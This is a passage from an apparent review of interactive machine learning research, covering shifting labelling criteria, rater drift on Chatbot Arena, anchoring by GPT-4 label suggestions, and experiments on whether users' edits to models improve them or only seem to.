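Crowdworkers can also help someone revise the categories themselves. Park (2024) describes DynamicLabels, in which crowdworkers annotate examples and suggest their own labels. Sixteen machine-learning practitioners used it on two datasets, and the suggestions helped them notice weaknesses in their label sets and consider other points of view.

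In a large collection, someone still has to work out which old labels a new definition affects. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes picking out the examples that the revision could affect and automatically relabelling those for which the new rule gives a clear answer. People then label only some of the ambiguous examples, which the program selects because it is uncertain about them and they represent many others. A program could do most of the relabelling if the user decided to exclude every page with a price on it, but she would have to look at many pages herself if she decided to exclude those "mainly trying to sell something".

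### Returning to an earlier model

Users can also change their minds about what they have taught a model. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues studied this in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010) using CueFlik, which learns to recognise a kind of image from examples that a user marks as positive or negative. After each round, CueFlik ranks the whole collection by how well each image fits.

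The researchers added a visual history of the models the user had trained. Users could compare these models, undo or redo a step, remove a label, or return to an earlier model. According to the 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, when participants had these features, they used them and ended up with better models in the same amount of time, even though they performed more actions. One participant compared working without the features to using a keyboard with no backspace key.

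The models improved especially for difficult concepts. This may be because users with difficult concepts are more likely to try an example, dislike the result and reconsider. Without a history, they can't easily undo an experiment, so they have reason to avoid the borderline examples that might improve the model most.

However, the history relies on the user to pick the better of two models, and users can misjudge this. It is also less precise than structured labelling. Going back five steps presumably undoes all five, including any correct labels, whereas moving a group changes only the labels she has reconsidered.

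### Criteria that shift while people grade

People who grade the output of language models also revise their standards as they go. Shankar and colleagues observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that relies on developers' judgement to choose good automatic checks for a model's answers (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024).

A developer using EvalGen starts by writing criteria, asking the tool to suggest some, or grading a few answers to get ideas. She chooses whether code or another language model will check each criterion. She then marks answers as good or bad until she presses a button labelled "I'm Tired". EvalGen generates several candidate checks for each criterion, keeps those that agree best with her grades, and shows her a report card of how well they match.

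The developers needed criteria to grade answers, but they also learned from grading what their criteria should be. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. A developer might begin by asking for "a short answer", see one that is short because it leaves out something important, and start to care about completeness. Her earlier grades still reflect the old criterion, so a check chosen to agree with all her grades is a compromise between her old and new criteria.

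In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds and continued to disagree even after the researchers simplified the task. The evaluators merged several criteria into a few general impressions and gave weight to an answer's length and number of references, even when the quality was doubtful. Even when their scores were unanimous, they gave different reasons. A model trained on such scores could learn to add references even if none of the evaluators wanted that.

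Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much ratings of the same idea change over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from a language model, and the seventh, written by a human, reappeared in the second round without warning.

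The two ratings of the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that her opinion had changed. The average rose by only 0.44 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Despite the paper's title, this is stronger evidence that ratings were unsteady than that they drifted in the same direction. The participants' priorities, such as how much originality mattered compared with feasibility, stayed about the same.

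Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues used each participant's first ratings to tune the system that selected ideas. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in each participant's rating of the repeated idea. Anyone who tunes a model to one batch of ratings could mistake such a change for an improvement. The tuning may still have had an effect, because the correction depends on re-ratings of a single idea and is uncertain by about half a point either way.

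A much larger study did find a shared drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The analysis used only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024.

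Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple rule. If qA and qB are the qualities that a voter perceives in the two answers, and r is the lowest quality she will accept, then:

she votes "both are bad" when max(qA, qB) < r

These votes averaged 17.1 per cent overall, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. The share rose in each of fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, and went from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent for the fourteen combined. But voters did not change their minds about which model was better, as the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

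A change in who was voting can't explain all of the rise. Individual voters showed a rise of 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those in 2023. (The site identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.) Harder questions could have produced a similar pattern, and the records don't include the questions. But the rise persisted after Chen and colleagues allowed for language, topic and difficulty ratings, and it appeared even for easy English prompts. Most likely, people had got used to better models. They may have raised their standard r, or examined the answers more closely and so lowered qA and qB, but we can't tell which from the votes.

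This kind of drift is predictable enough to correct. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that collects ratings could do the same by regularly including answers from a fixed model. Otherwise, "bad" labels from 2023 and 2024 would go into the same training set even though raters applied different standards.

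### When people move towards the model

Users can also change what they ask of a model in response to how it behaves, as the students did when they adjusted their goals to suit Wekinator. That system learns from pairs of gestures and sounds and fills in the sounds for gestures in between. Training it also taught the students to spot noise in their examples and to give clearer ones. A professional cellist who was training it to recognise her gestures learned from its failures that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

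Suggested labels influence people more directly. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). The main task was to label 200 quotations from New York community conversations about health and vaccination. The 20 possible labels included "Family & friends", under reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

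Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels from GPT-4, presented as plain suggestions, as suggestions marked as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain suggestions) |
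| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4 gave the same labels throughout, and its F1 score rose by 0.32 only because its suggestions had changed the labels it was scored against. In an interactive system, where the model does change, a developer could easily mistake such a rise for learning. The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. These annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better.

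The shift was large enough to change what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Without help, annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With plain suggestions from GPT-4, they found it in 19.

Some of the change in the annotators' labelling may have been an improvement, not just deference to the suggestions. Twenty labels are a lot to keep in mind, and people working alone agreed with one another only poorly to moderately. A suggestion could remind someone of a label they had overlooked. Access to suggestions also made no significant difference to how often people failed the basic comprehension checks. Determining whether the suggestions helped or unduly influenced people would require trustworthy answers from people who knew the material well and hadn't seen the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues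 also note that specialists might be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

Suggestions don't always influence people so strongly. In Daee and colleagues' study of product reviews, participants' answers matched the model's estimates only somewhat more closely when they could see the estimates. They had to judge each word on a slider, which may take more thought than accepting a ready-made label, particularly a plausible one. A designer can at least measure this influence by hiding the suggestions for a random share of examples, and can score the model using only the labels people give without suggestions.

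### Mistake or better judgement

Whether a changed label is an error depends partly on who has the authority to say what is right. The University of Cambridge lecture distinguishes four kinds of judgement that people give to learning systems: recognising something by perception, such as a handwritten digit; applying expert knowledge; judging a common human experience, such as an emotion; and expressing one's own intentions or wishes. A clearly written digit has a right answer that doesn't depend on the labeller, so changing a correct label introduces an error. When a user sorts her own email, she is the only authority on which messages matter to her. If she has changed her mind, her new label is correct and the old one is out of date.

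Expert judgements are more awkward because both can happen at once. According to the lecture, clinicians apply different criteria when they reassess a patient. They may have had more training since the first assessment, or be responding to something about the situation without realising it. The nine experts with their 200 web pages were probably in a similar position. Some had settled on a clearer definition, and some had probably forgotten the old one.

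To help separate learning from noise, a researcher could follow up by showing each person her two conflicting labels, without revealing which came first, and asking which she now prefers. People would seem to have learned something if they usually chose the later label, but the changes would look more like noise if they chose each label about half the time. When a model has suggested the later label, the researcher would also need to hide the suggestion and wait long enough for people to forget it.

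Another approach is to ask questions that people answer more consistently. In Assess MS, a project to measure the severity of multiple sclerosis from patient videos, neurologists had trouble giving consistent scores. The developers let them compare and sort several videos at once, then reconstructed the scores from the order. This improved the algorithm's accuracy by 10 per cent. The developers also found that the comparisons that would have helped the algorithm most, those between very similar videos, were the hardest for people to make.

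The Chatbot Arena votes also suggest that people's comparisons stay stable while their absolute standards change. A user may reliably rank her messages from least to most like spam, but she must still decide how spam-like a message has to be before it is filtered out, and that threshold is the part of her judgement most likely to change.

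## Experiments that measure the model before and after users change it

A model may not improve even when its labels are consistent and its user is satisfied. Several experiments have scored models on held-out examples before and after users changed the models. Scores rose in some experiments and fell in others, partly because the circumstances differed.

### Twenty-five people and 56 words

Wu and colleagues asked 25 students and researchers with some training in machine learning to improve a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The program was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its features (the properties of an example that a model uses to reach its answer) were about 6,460 words and short phrases.

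Each participant had a different random sample of 400 reviews for training and 100 for the development set. The procedure went like this:

1. The system picked 56 words whose presence said most about whether a training review was positive. It showed them one at a time, each with ten snippets from reviews.
2. For each word, it trained one model with the word and one without, and displayed both models' F1 scores on the development set.
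3. The participant marked the word as relevant or not relevant. If she chose "not relevant", the system removed it and retrained the model before showing the next word.

Wu and colleagues then scored everyone's first and last models on the same 2,500 held-out reviews.

| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, which participants could see | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Held-out test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

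Participants saw the score rise by four points while the model got no better at judging new reviews. Wu and colleagues report that the drop of 0.011 on the test set was not significant (p = 0.230). That p-value is inconsistent with their reported standard deviation of 0.019, which would put the average for 25 people nearly three standard errors below zero. One of the numbers may be a misprint, but none of them is evidence of an improvement.

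The models also got better and worse along the way, even for participants who finished with an improved model. Wu and colleagues looked for something that distinguished these participants, such as the order of the words or how many they kept, but found nothing. They suspect these participants were mostly lucky.

### How the displayed score can rise by itself

Suppose that removing a word makes no real difference to a model, but changes its answer on 4 of the 100 development reviews. Each change is equally likely to fix an error or create one. The number of correct answers then changes as follows:

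| Change in correct answers | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

A user who removes the word only when the score goes up keeps the lucky results and avoids the unlucky ones. Her average gain per word is:

4 × 1/16 + 2 × 4/16 = 0.75 correct answers

Removing ten such words could raise the accuracy on screen by about seven points without changing accuracy on new reviews. The gains would shrink as fewer errors remained to fix in the development set. If the development set had 1,000 reviews and removing a word still changed 4 per cent of the answers, the average gain would be only about a quarter of a point per word, because chance differences average out more in a larger set.

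In the experiment, including or excluding a single word changed the displayed F1 by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. One word out of thousands can hardly matter that much, so most of the difference was presumably noise from the small development set and the randomness in building a random forest. As with the double use of data described earlier, the same examples guided the changes and then appeared to confirm them.

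### Intuition against the score

Participants didn't simply chase the score. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to their decisions, which comes to roughly:

log-odds of keeping a word = −1.67 + 1.10 × score advantage + 3.27 × emotional strength

The score advantage is how much better the model scored with the word than without it. Emotional strength comes from a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. Both are rescaled so that their weights can be compared, and the formula omits a small interaction term. A word's emotional strength had about three times the weight of its score advantage.

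Participants removed 28 words on average, but removal gave the better score for only about half of those. Going by the averages, their choices matched the better-scoring option for about 30 of the 56 words, compared with the 28 expected if they had ignored the score. They may have followed the score mainly when the difference between the two options was large, which would help explain why the displayed score still rose.

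A separate experiment with 100 crowdworkers produced nearly the same weights. Its scores were invented so that high and low scores appeared equally often with emotional and neutral words. People took longer to decide when the score contradicted their intuition. Training in machine learning made people's decisions more uniform but didn't make them rely more on the score. Participants with this training rated the score's importance at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 3.24 among the crowdworkers.

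The dictionary is a crude measure of intuition. It rates "Oscar" as neutral, for example, though the word is high praise in a film review.

### What 97,200 simulated runs added

Wu and colleagues then replaced the participants with a program, to see whether other users, data or algorithms would have given a different result. They ran 100 repeats of every combination of:

- three ways of deciding (by emotional strength, by score, or by the mixture that people had used);
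- three ways of editing (deleting features, replacing words with longer phrases, or fixing one misclassified text at a time);
- three datasets (film reviews, tweets and emails);
- three amounts of data;
- three learning algorithms;
- four strengths of regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Each simulated user continued until it had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so tiredness couldn't explain a poor result.

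None of the three ways of deciding improved the models on average. A simulated user that always followed the score did no better than one that ignored it. The amount of data did make a difference:

| Examples for training and development | Effect of the edits on held-out F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | Small gain |
| 1,000 | No clear effect |
| 5,000 | Small loss |

The gain and the loss are both statistically clear, partly because each row covers 32,400 runs. The amount of data affected the final F1 much more than the edits did, so Wu and colleagues suggest that users might do better to label more examples.

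A likely reason for the pattern is that a person can often recognize a useful word when the program has too few examples to distinguish it from a coincidence. Thousands of examples are better evidence than the person's guess, and deleting a word discards some of that evidence.

The simulations don't entirely match the experiment with people. The participants worked with 500 film reviews, and simulated edits helped slightly both with 500 examples and with film reviews. The effects were small in both directions, so the safest conclusion is that this kind of editing achieves very little.

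Larger gains were possible when the model started out poor. In a pilot with only five training examples, edits improved the models, which still performed close to random guessing. Edits also improved a very strongly regularised model, but it remained poor.

Wu and colleagues say they have not shown that interactive machine learning fails. They studied only one kind of input, choosing word features, and used classical classifiers, not neural networks. Their participants were working on somebody else's problem and might have paid more attention to the score if the model had been their own. The system showed participants only scores and snippets, and it carried out every decision exactly as given. Wu and colleagues suspect that other tasks built from many small, local decisions have the same weakness, but they didn't test any.

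### Editing a news profile

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) reported in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* that news readers did worse when they could edit their own profiles. Their system, YourNews, built a profile from the 100 most important keywords in the articles a person had opened, and ranked new articles by how closely their words matched it. In the editable version, users could see the keywords, remove them or add their own, and the rankings changed immediately. The ordinary version built the same kind of profile but hid it.

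Ten graduate students played the part of analysts collecting material for reports on school security and food contamination. Each student used the editable version for one topic and the ordinary version for the other. They worked in two sessions and spent 15 minutes on each topic per session. Annotators had judged the relevance of all 456 articles that the system showed to anyone.

| | Ordinary version | Editable version |
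|---|---|---|
| Share of articles in the users' reports that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The editable version's recommendations were also worse. In the second session, more than 90 per cent of the ordinary version's top-ranked articles were relevant, compared with an average of about 71 per cent of the editable version's top 20. Ahn and colleagues describe the difference as highly significant, but the study had ten participants, so they probably counted each person's many recommendation lists as separate evidence.

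People who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. The table gives the number of keywords each participant changed and the share of the top 20 articles that were relevant:

| School security: changes | Relevant | Food contamination: changes | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 6 or more: 7 | 0.84 | 6 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.61 |

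The trend is weak for food contamination, and for school security it depends heavily on one person, who made 16 changes, 15 of them removals. Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one, but they got this figure by trying different weights until the line fitted best, with only five people per topic. Poor recommendations could also have led people to make more edits, rather than the edits making the recommendations worse. However, the two people with the worst results got good recommendations from the ordinary version on their other topic (0.95 and 0.79).

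Some of the apparent harm may come from how the researchers measured success. Participants complained that the system kept recommending stories they had already read in another form. Some may have removed keywords to avoid this repetition, which would lower the precision score because a repeated story is still relevant to the topic. Participants nevertheless rated the editable version slightly higher. The next section covers how well people judge their own edits.

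A companion experiment, *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), gave a less clear result. Twenty graduate students used a news system that learned either from every story they opened or from stories they explicitly chose to track or block. In the second version, they could also revise their earlier choices. Recommendation quality did not differ significantly between the two versions. Only a handful of people revised anything, and the person who made the most revisions on each topic had the lowest precision. But in three of the four comparisons, someone who had revised nothing scored almost as badly.

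Ahn and colleagues had hoped to overturn an earlier result by Annika Waern, who found in 2004 that users could improve a poor or incomplete profile but usually harmed a good one. Waern's users had to wait for the next batch of news to see what their changes had done. YourNews users got immediate feedback but apparently still didn't learn from their mistakes. Ahn and colleagues think these users couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

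Control over keywords does help in some settings. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searching for documents did 15 per cent better when they could see and change the terms that the system added to their query. A new query contains little information about what the searcher wants, so she can add much more to it than to a profile that already works well.

### Pointing out words instead of deleting them

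People can recognise useful words better than a program that has seen few examples. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones asked eight people to judge whether words and phrases would help identify a topic, such as baseball or a particular hurricane. On average, the participants found 65 per cent of the 20 most useful words and phrases, while a program that had learned from 50 labelled documents found 38 per cent. People took about 3 seconds to judge a word or phrase and 14 seconds to judge a whole document.

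Raghavan and colleagues also tested how much an ideal choice of features could help, using a program that had access to all the labels. On the task of separating messages about cars from messages about motorcycles, the ideal choice raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.72 with seven labelled documents. With 1,000 labelled documents, a classifier that used every feature reached 0.90. In their own system, the researchers therefore multiplied the features people chose by ten and kept the others, in case people had overlooked something useful.

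In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2011), Wong, Oberst and colleagues gave 43 people, mostly students and none from computer science, 24 messages already sorted into four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants had 12 minutes to highlight any text that would help a program recognise each topic. They made about 32 suggestions each. Around 40 per cent were features the program didn't already have, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the combination of "cold" and "flu".

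The program classifies a new message by comparing it with the training messages and giving the most similar ones the most influence. Wong and colleagues used the suggestions to adjust the similarity:

adjustment = weight of words linked to the training message's topic − (weight of words linked to other topics) ÷ 3

Suppose a user has linked "shuttle" to outer space and "sale" to things for sale, and a new message contains both words, each with a weight of 0.3. Training messages about space and those about things for sale each get an adjustment of 0.3 − 0.3/3 = 0.2. Messages about medicine get 0 − 0.6/3 = −0.2, so they have less influence. The other words in the new message still affect how it is classified.

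On held-out messages, participants' suggestions significantly raised the average F1. The gain was smaller than with ideal suggestions, which had raised the average F1 from 0.65 to 0.78 in a separate test with ten words per topic. Some participants' suggestions made the model worse, but this happened less often with Wong and colleagues' method than with a rival method that used the same suggestions, so the harm came partly from how the program used the suggestions.

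Participants in this study never saw a score, so they couldn't tune their suggestions to one. They also chose words for their meaning. Nobody picked "writes", which was statistically the most informative word for medicine. It presumably worked because of some peculiarity in how those messages quoted one another, so a program that relied on it could fail elsewhere.

### Explaining the model first

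Another approach is to show users why the model made a mistake before they try to fix it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) calls this explanatory debugging. The system explains each prediction, and the user corrects the explanation, for example by adding or removing a word or changing how much a word counts. Participants who used the prototype understood the learning system 52 per cent better than those who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

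Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily produce a better final model. Wu and colleagues note that F1 generally rose as Kulesza's participants gave more feedback, but that feedback on features didn't always produce the most accurate classifier. They also object that the prototype had no development set, so users could overfit to the test data without noticing. The evidence that explanations help people understand a model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve its performance on new examples.

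Explanations can also cover the whole model. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) did this for small neural networks that classify text. These networks turn each text into 30 numbers, called hidden features, and use them to choose a category. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers said which category each cloud suggested, and the researchers switched off any feature where the majority's answer didn't match how the network used it. They then retrained the final layer.

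One network had learned to tell Christian from atheist messages in an online discussion group. Many of its strongest clues for atheism were the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Gregg. The crowdworkers' answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features, with these results:

| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New messages from the same discussion group | 0.853 | 0.828 |
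| Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The names helped within the group, so switching them off reduced accuracy there somewhat. They were useless on other websites, where the network did much better without them. The crowdworkers could recognise this because they knew what the words meant, but nothing in the training data showed that the names were unreliable.

When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the method to reduce gender bias, it worked on a network that distinguished surgeons from nurses but increased bias in one that detected abusive language. Many of the second network's features combined abuse with references to women, and crowdworkers kept them because they did indicate abuse. One annotator with stricter instructions then switched off every feature that involved gender. This reduced most measures of bias but lowered F1 by 4 per cent on one dataset and 1 per cent on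 another.

### Cells, roots and hearts

Unlike word edits, corrections to outlines give the program new examples with the right answers, which should in principle make the program easier to improve. The evidence comes from very few annotators, and Sporring reviews most of it.

Cellpose 2.0 is a program that outlines cells in microscope images. The user corrects its outlines on one image, the program retrains, and the user moves on to the next image, which should need fewer corrections. In a test on two kinds of image, one annotator had to draw 167 cells by hand for the first kind and 158 for the second, compared with 663 and 897 with conventional labelling. After 100 to 200 hand-drawn cells, the program agreed with the annotator on test images almost as well as the annotator agreed with their own earlier work.

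Not all of these large savings come from the interaction, because only the interactive version started from a model already trained on other cells. The study counts drawn cells, which leaves out the time spent checking the rest.

The test described earlier of RootPainter, a program for outlining plant roots, was a fairer comparison because it allowed equal time for correcting and for full labelling. Correcting led by only 0.05, about the size of the standard error of each result (0.04 and 0.07), so the test could have missed a real advantage or a modest disadvantage.

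A single physician used RootPainter3D, a version for medical scans, to outline 933 hearts. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds, compared with 421 seconds by hand. By then the program had learned from more than 900 corrected hearts, so the average saving per heart over the whole project must have been smaller. The timings exclude pauses of 20 seconds or longer.

It's fairly clear that these programs learned from the corrections, but less clear that they learned more than they would have from ordinary labelling in the same time, or that people other than the developers and specialists who tested them would do as well.

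### Labels, rules and prompts

With a language model, a user can describe what she wants instead of labelling examples or choosing words. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared the three approaches. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to filter comments on videos about gun control. Each participant first sorted 100 comments into "keep" and "remove", which gave her a personal test set. She then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

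- **Labels:** she marked comments to keep or remove, and the system used active learning to choose the next ones.
- **Rules:** she listed words and phrases, with exceptions, and the system suggested similar ones.
- **Prompts:** she described the comments to remove, with examples if she liked, and GPT-4 applied the description.

For half of the comments, no more than 75 per cent of participants agreed on what to do, so a single shared filter would have matched many people's preferences poorly.

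Prompts gave the best F1, by 0.14 over labels and 0.11 over rules. Accuracy was practically the same for all three. This can happen because F1 gives no credit for good comments that a filter leaves alone. Take a made-up case in which a participant wants to remove 35 of her 100 comments:

| | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious filter | 14 | 6 | 73% | 0.51 |
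| Broad filter | 22 | 14 | 73% | 0.62 |

The broad filter has a higher F1, but someone who hates losing good comments might prefer the cautious one. In the experiment, prompts did better almost entirely because they had higher recall.

Wang and colleagues scored each filter every 30 seconds. With prompts, the average participant reached 95 per cent of their best F1 within five minutes and improved little after that. With labels and rules, F1 started much lower and rose slowly throughout. Precision levelled off or fell with prompts and rules, because participants found it easier to add another kind of unwanted comment than to make an existing description more exact.

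Participants found it frustrating to correct the prompts. One pasted a comment she wanted removed into her prompt, and GPT-4 still kept it. Another couldn't work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". Many had trouble explaining differences of degree, such as between a mild insult and a serious attack. Some responded by writing prompts that just listed banned words, or by filling them with examples, so they were again writing rules and labeling examples.

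The test was reasonably independent because participants got no scores on their 100 comments while building the filters, but they had read those comments beforehand and may have had some of them in mind. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023. Current models follow detailed instructions much better, so the plateau would probably come later and at a higher level today. Even with a better model, users still have to work out what they want, which is why participants with vague but strong preferences found labelling easiest.

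### What separates help from harm

Wong's participants had 24 messages, while Wu's had 400 reviews. Wong's participants also highlighted words instead of deleting them, and they saw no score. Any of these differences could explain why one group improved its models and the other didn't. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because fewer things differ.

The amount of existing data is the best-supported explanation for when users' changes help. Wu's simulations showed a gain with 500 examples and a loss with 5,000, and Raghavan's ideal choice of features stopped being an advantage once there were enough labelled documents. Users help most when a model is new, or when it is given a kind of example that was rare in its training data.

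The effect of users' input depends on both the kind of input and how the program uses it. Wong and colleagues fed the same suggestions to two algorithms, and the suggestions did more harm in one than in the other. A program that gives a user's suggestion some extra weight can recover from a bad one if the data contradict it, but a program can no longer use a word that the user has deleted. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend treating users' decisions as uncertain evidence rather than commands. Corrected outlines are safer in one respect, because they add evidence without removing any, though the program still learns the wrong thing from a wrong outline.

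The main evidence that the quality of the starting model matters is Waern's finding that users improved poor profiles and harmed good ones. This may be partly because good profiles have less room to improve. If 90 per cent of a system's top recommendations are already relevant, edits can raise that figure by at most 10 points but can lower it by up to 90. Models with more data also tend to be better, so it's hard to separate the effect of quality from that of the amount of data.

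None of these experiments compared users who saw the results of an independent test with users who didn't. Showing users the test score would soon turn the test set into another development set. Wu and colleagues suggest a reusable holdout, a technique that limits how much users can learn about individual test examples each time they see the score. A simpler safeguard would be to hide the test and have the system reject any update that lowered the score.

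Even that safeguard depends on testing the model on the right examples. In the study by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, the crowdworkers' changes made the network much better on text from the rest of the web, but the safeguard would have rejected those changes if the network had been tested only on messages from the original discussion group.

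## Experiments on whether users can tell that a model has changed

Most users have no held-out test set, so they judge a model by the outputs they happen to see. The model's perceived accuracy is the share of those outputs that they believe to be right. Several experiments have compared perceived accuracy with actual accuracy. Some use sham updates, in which researchers tell people that the model has learned from them when it hasn't changed. Any change that people then report can't be due to the model's learning.

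### Correcting a program that finds faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 crowdworkers to review a simulated program that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. The researchers had placed all the boxes themselves and included deliberate mistakes, such as putting a box around an object or leaving a face without one. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images and estimated the program's accuracy after each round.

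About half the participants could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. The other participants only marked each image as right or wrong, and understood that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

The researchers also varied the program's accuracy:

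| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Declining | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Everybody saw 18 errors in 90 images, and only the timing of the errors differed between versions. People who gave corrections estimated lower accuracy than those who didn't, whichever version they saw, and they also trusted the program less (p < 0.01 for both). Honeycutt and colleagues had expected them to think better of a program that improved and worse of one that didn't. The effects were small. Giving corrections accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

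People did notice the changes in accuracy, though. At the end they rated how much the program had changed on a five-point scale, and about 40 per cent of the variation in those ratings came from which version they had seen. Giving corrections made no significant difference to them. The reported effect sizes allow a rough estimate of how well the ratings separated the groups:

| Pair of participants | How often the first would give the higher rating |
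|---|---|
| One saw improvement, one saw decline | 92% |
| One saw improvement, one saw steady accuracy | 83% |
| One saw steady accuracy, one saw decline | 64% |

These figures depend on the assumption that the ratings follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true on a five-point scale. Even so, it was clearly easier for users to tell improving accuracy from steady accuracy than to tell steady accuracy from declining accuracy.

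The task was also easier than judging a real model. Accuracy changed by 20 percentage points, and the researchers had fixed the number of errors, so someone in the improving group saw exactly nine errors in the first round and three in the last. A real model with the same accuracies would sometimes have made more than three errors in the last round by chance.

Participants who gave corrections also rated how much they agreed that the program used their input correctly. Those who saw its accuracy improve agreed more than those who saw it stay steady, but those who saw it decline did not differ significantly from either group. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who saw the decline may have remembered giving the program a lot of input, because they made more corrections in the last round than in either earlier one. The groups had only about 26 people each, so the study could easily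 have missed a difference.

The researchers' main explanation for the low accuracy estimates is that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Participants could approve a good image quickly but had to redraw the boxes on a bad one. They may also have resented the extra work. But only the participants who redrew boxes believed the program was learning, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the work from those of the belief.

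### Three experiments with accuracy fixed at 80 per cent

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tried to separate the two. The first of their three new experiments used the face-finding task again, with accuracy at 80 per cent in every round. Participants either redrew boxes or only marked images right or wrong, and some in each group were told that the program was learning from them, which made four groups. There were 107 participants, but those in two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this isn't an independent repeat.

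Telling participants that the program was learning made no significant difference to perceived accuracy (p = 0.676), perceived change or trust. But those participants may not have been very convinced. Their average answer when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly was 4.71 on a seven-point scale, only slightly above neutral. Judging from the spread of answers, over 40 per cent were probably neutral or doubtful.

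Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was significant in the experiment on redrawing boxes. They give p = 0.050 for perceived accuracy, although the test statistic they report corresponds to about 0.057. The effect was nearly as large as in the 2020 experiment, so it may have missed significance because the sample was smaller. People who redrew boxes rated the program's change over time more negatively, but the difference was barely significant, and the 2020 experiment had found none. Together, the two experiments suggest that correcting obvious mistakes slightly lowers people's opinion of a program.

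The clearest result, which the researchers hadn't set out to study, was that perceived accuracy fell from the first round to the third although real accuracy never changed. This may help explain the asymmetry found in 2020. If a steady program seems to be getting slightly worse, its ratings will be closer to those of a program that really is declining.

The other two experiments used text. Participants read textbook passages and saw a classifier's prediction of whether each came from a history book or a computer science book, along with the five words that had contributed most to the prediction. The classifier was real this time, but the researchers had deliberately damaged it so that it treated words such as "hardware" as signs of history. One group gave no feedback that they thought the classifier would use. A second group corrected the predictions and rated the words, and a third could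 also choose better words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the classifier would update between rounds, but it never did.

| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowdworkers | 144 crowdworkers | 94 students |
| Outputs per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Errors per round | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
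| Variation accounted for by the round | 2.2% | 16.6% | 4.5% |

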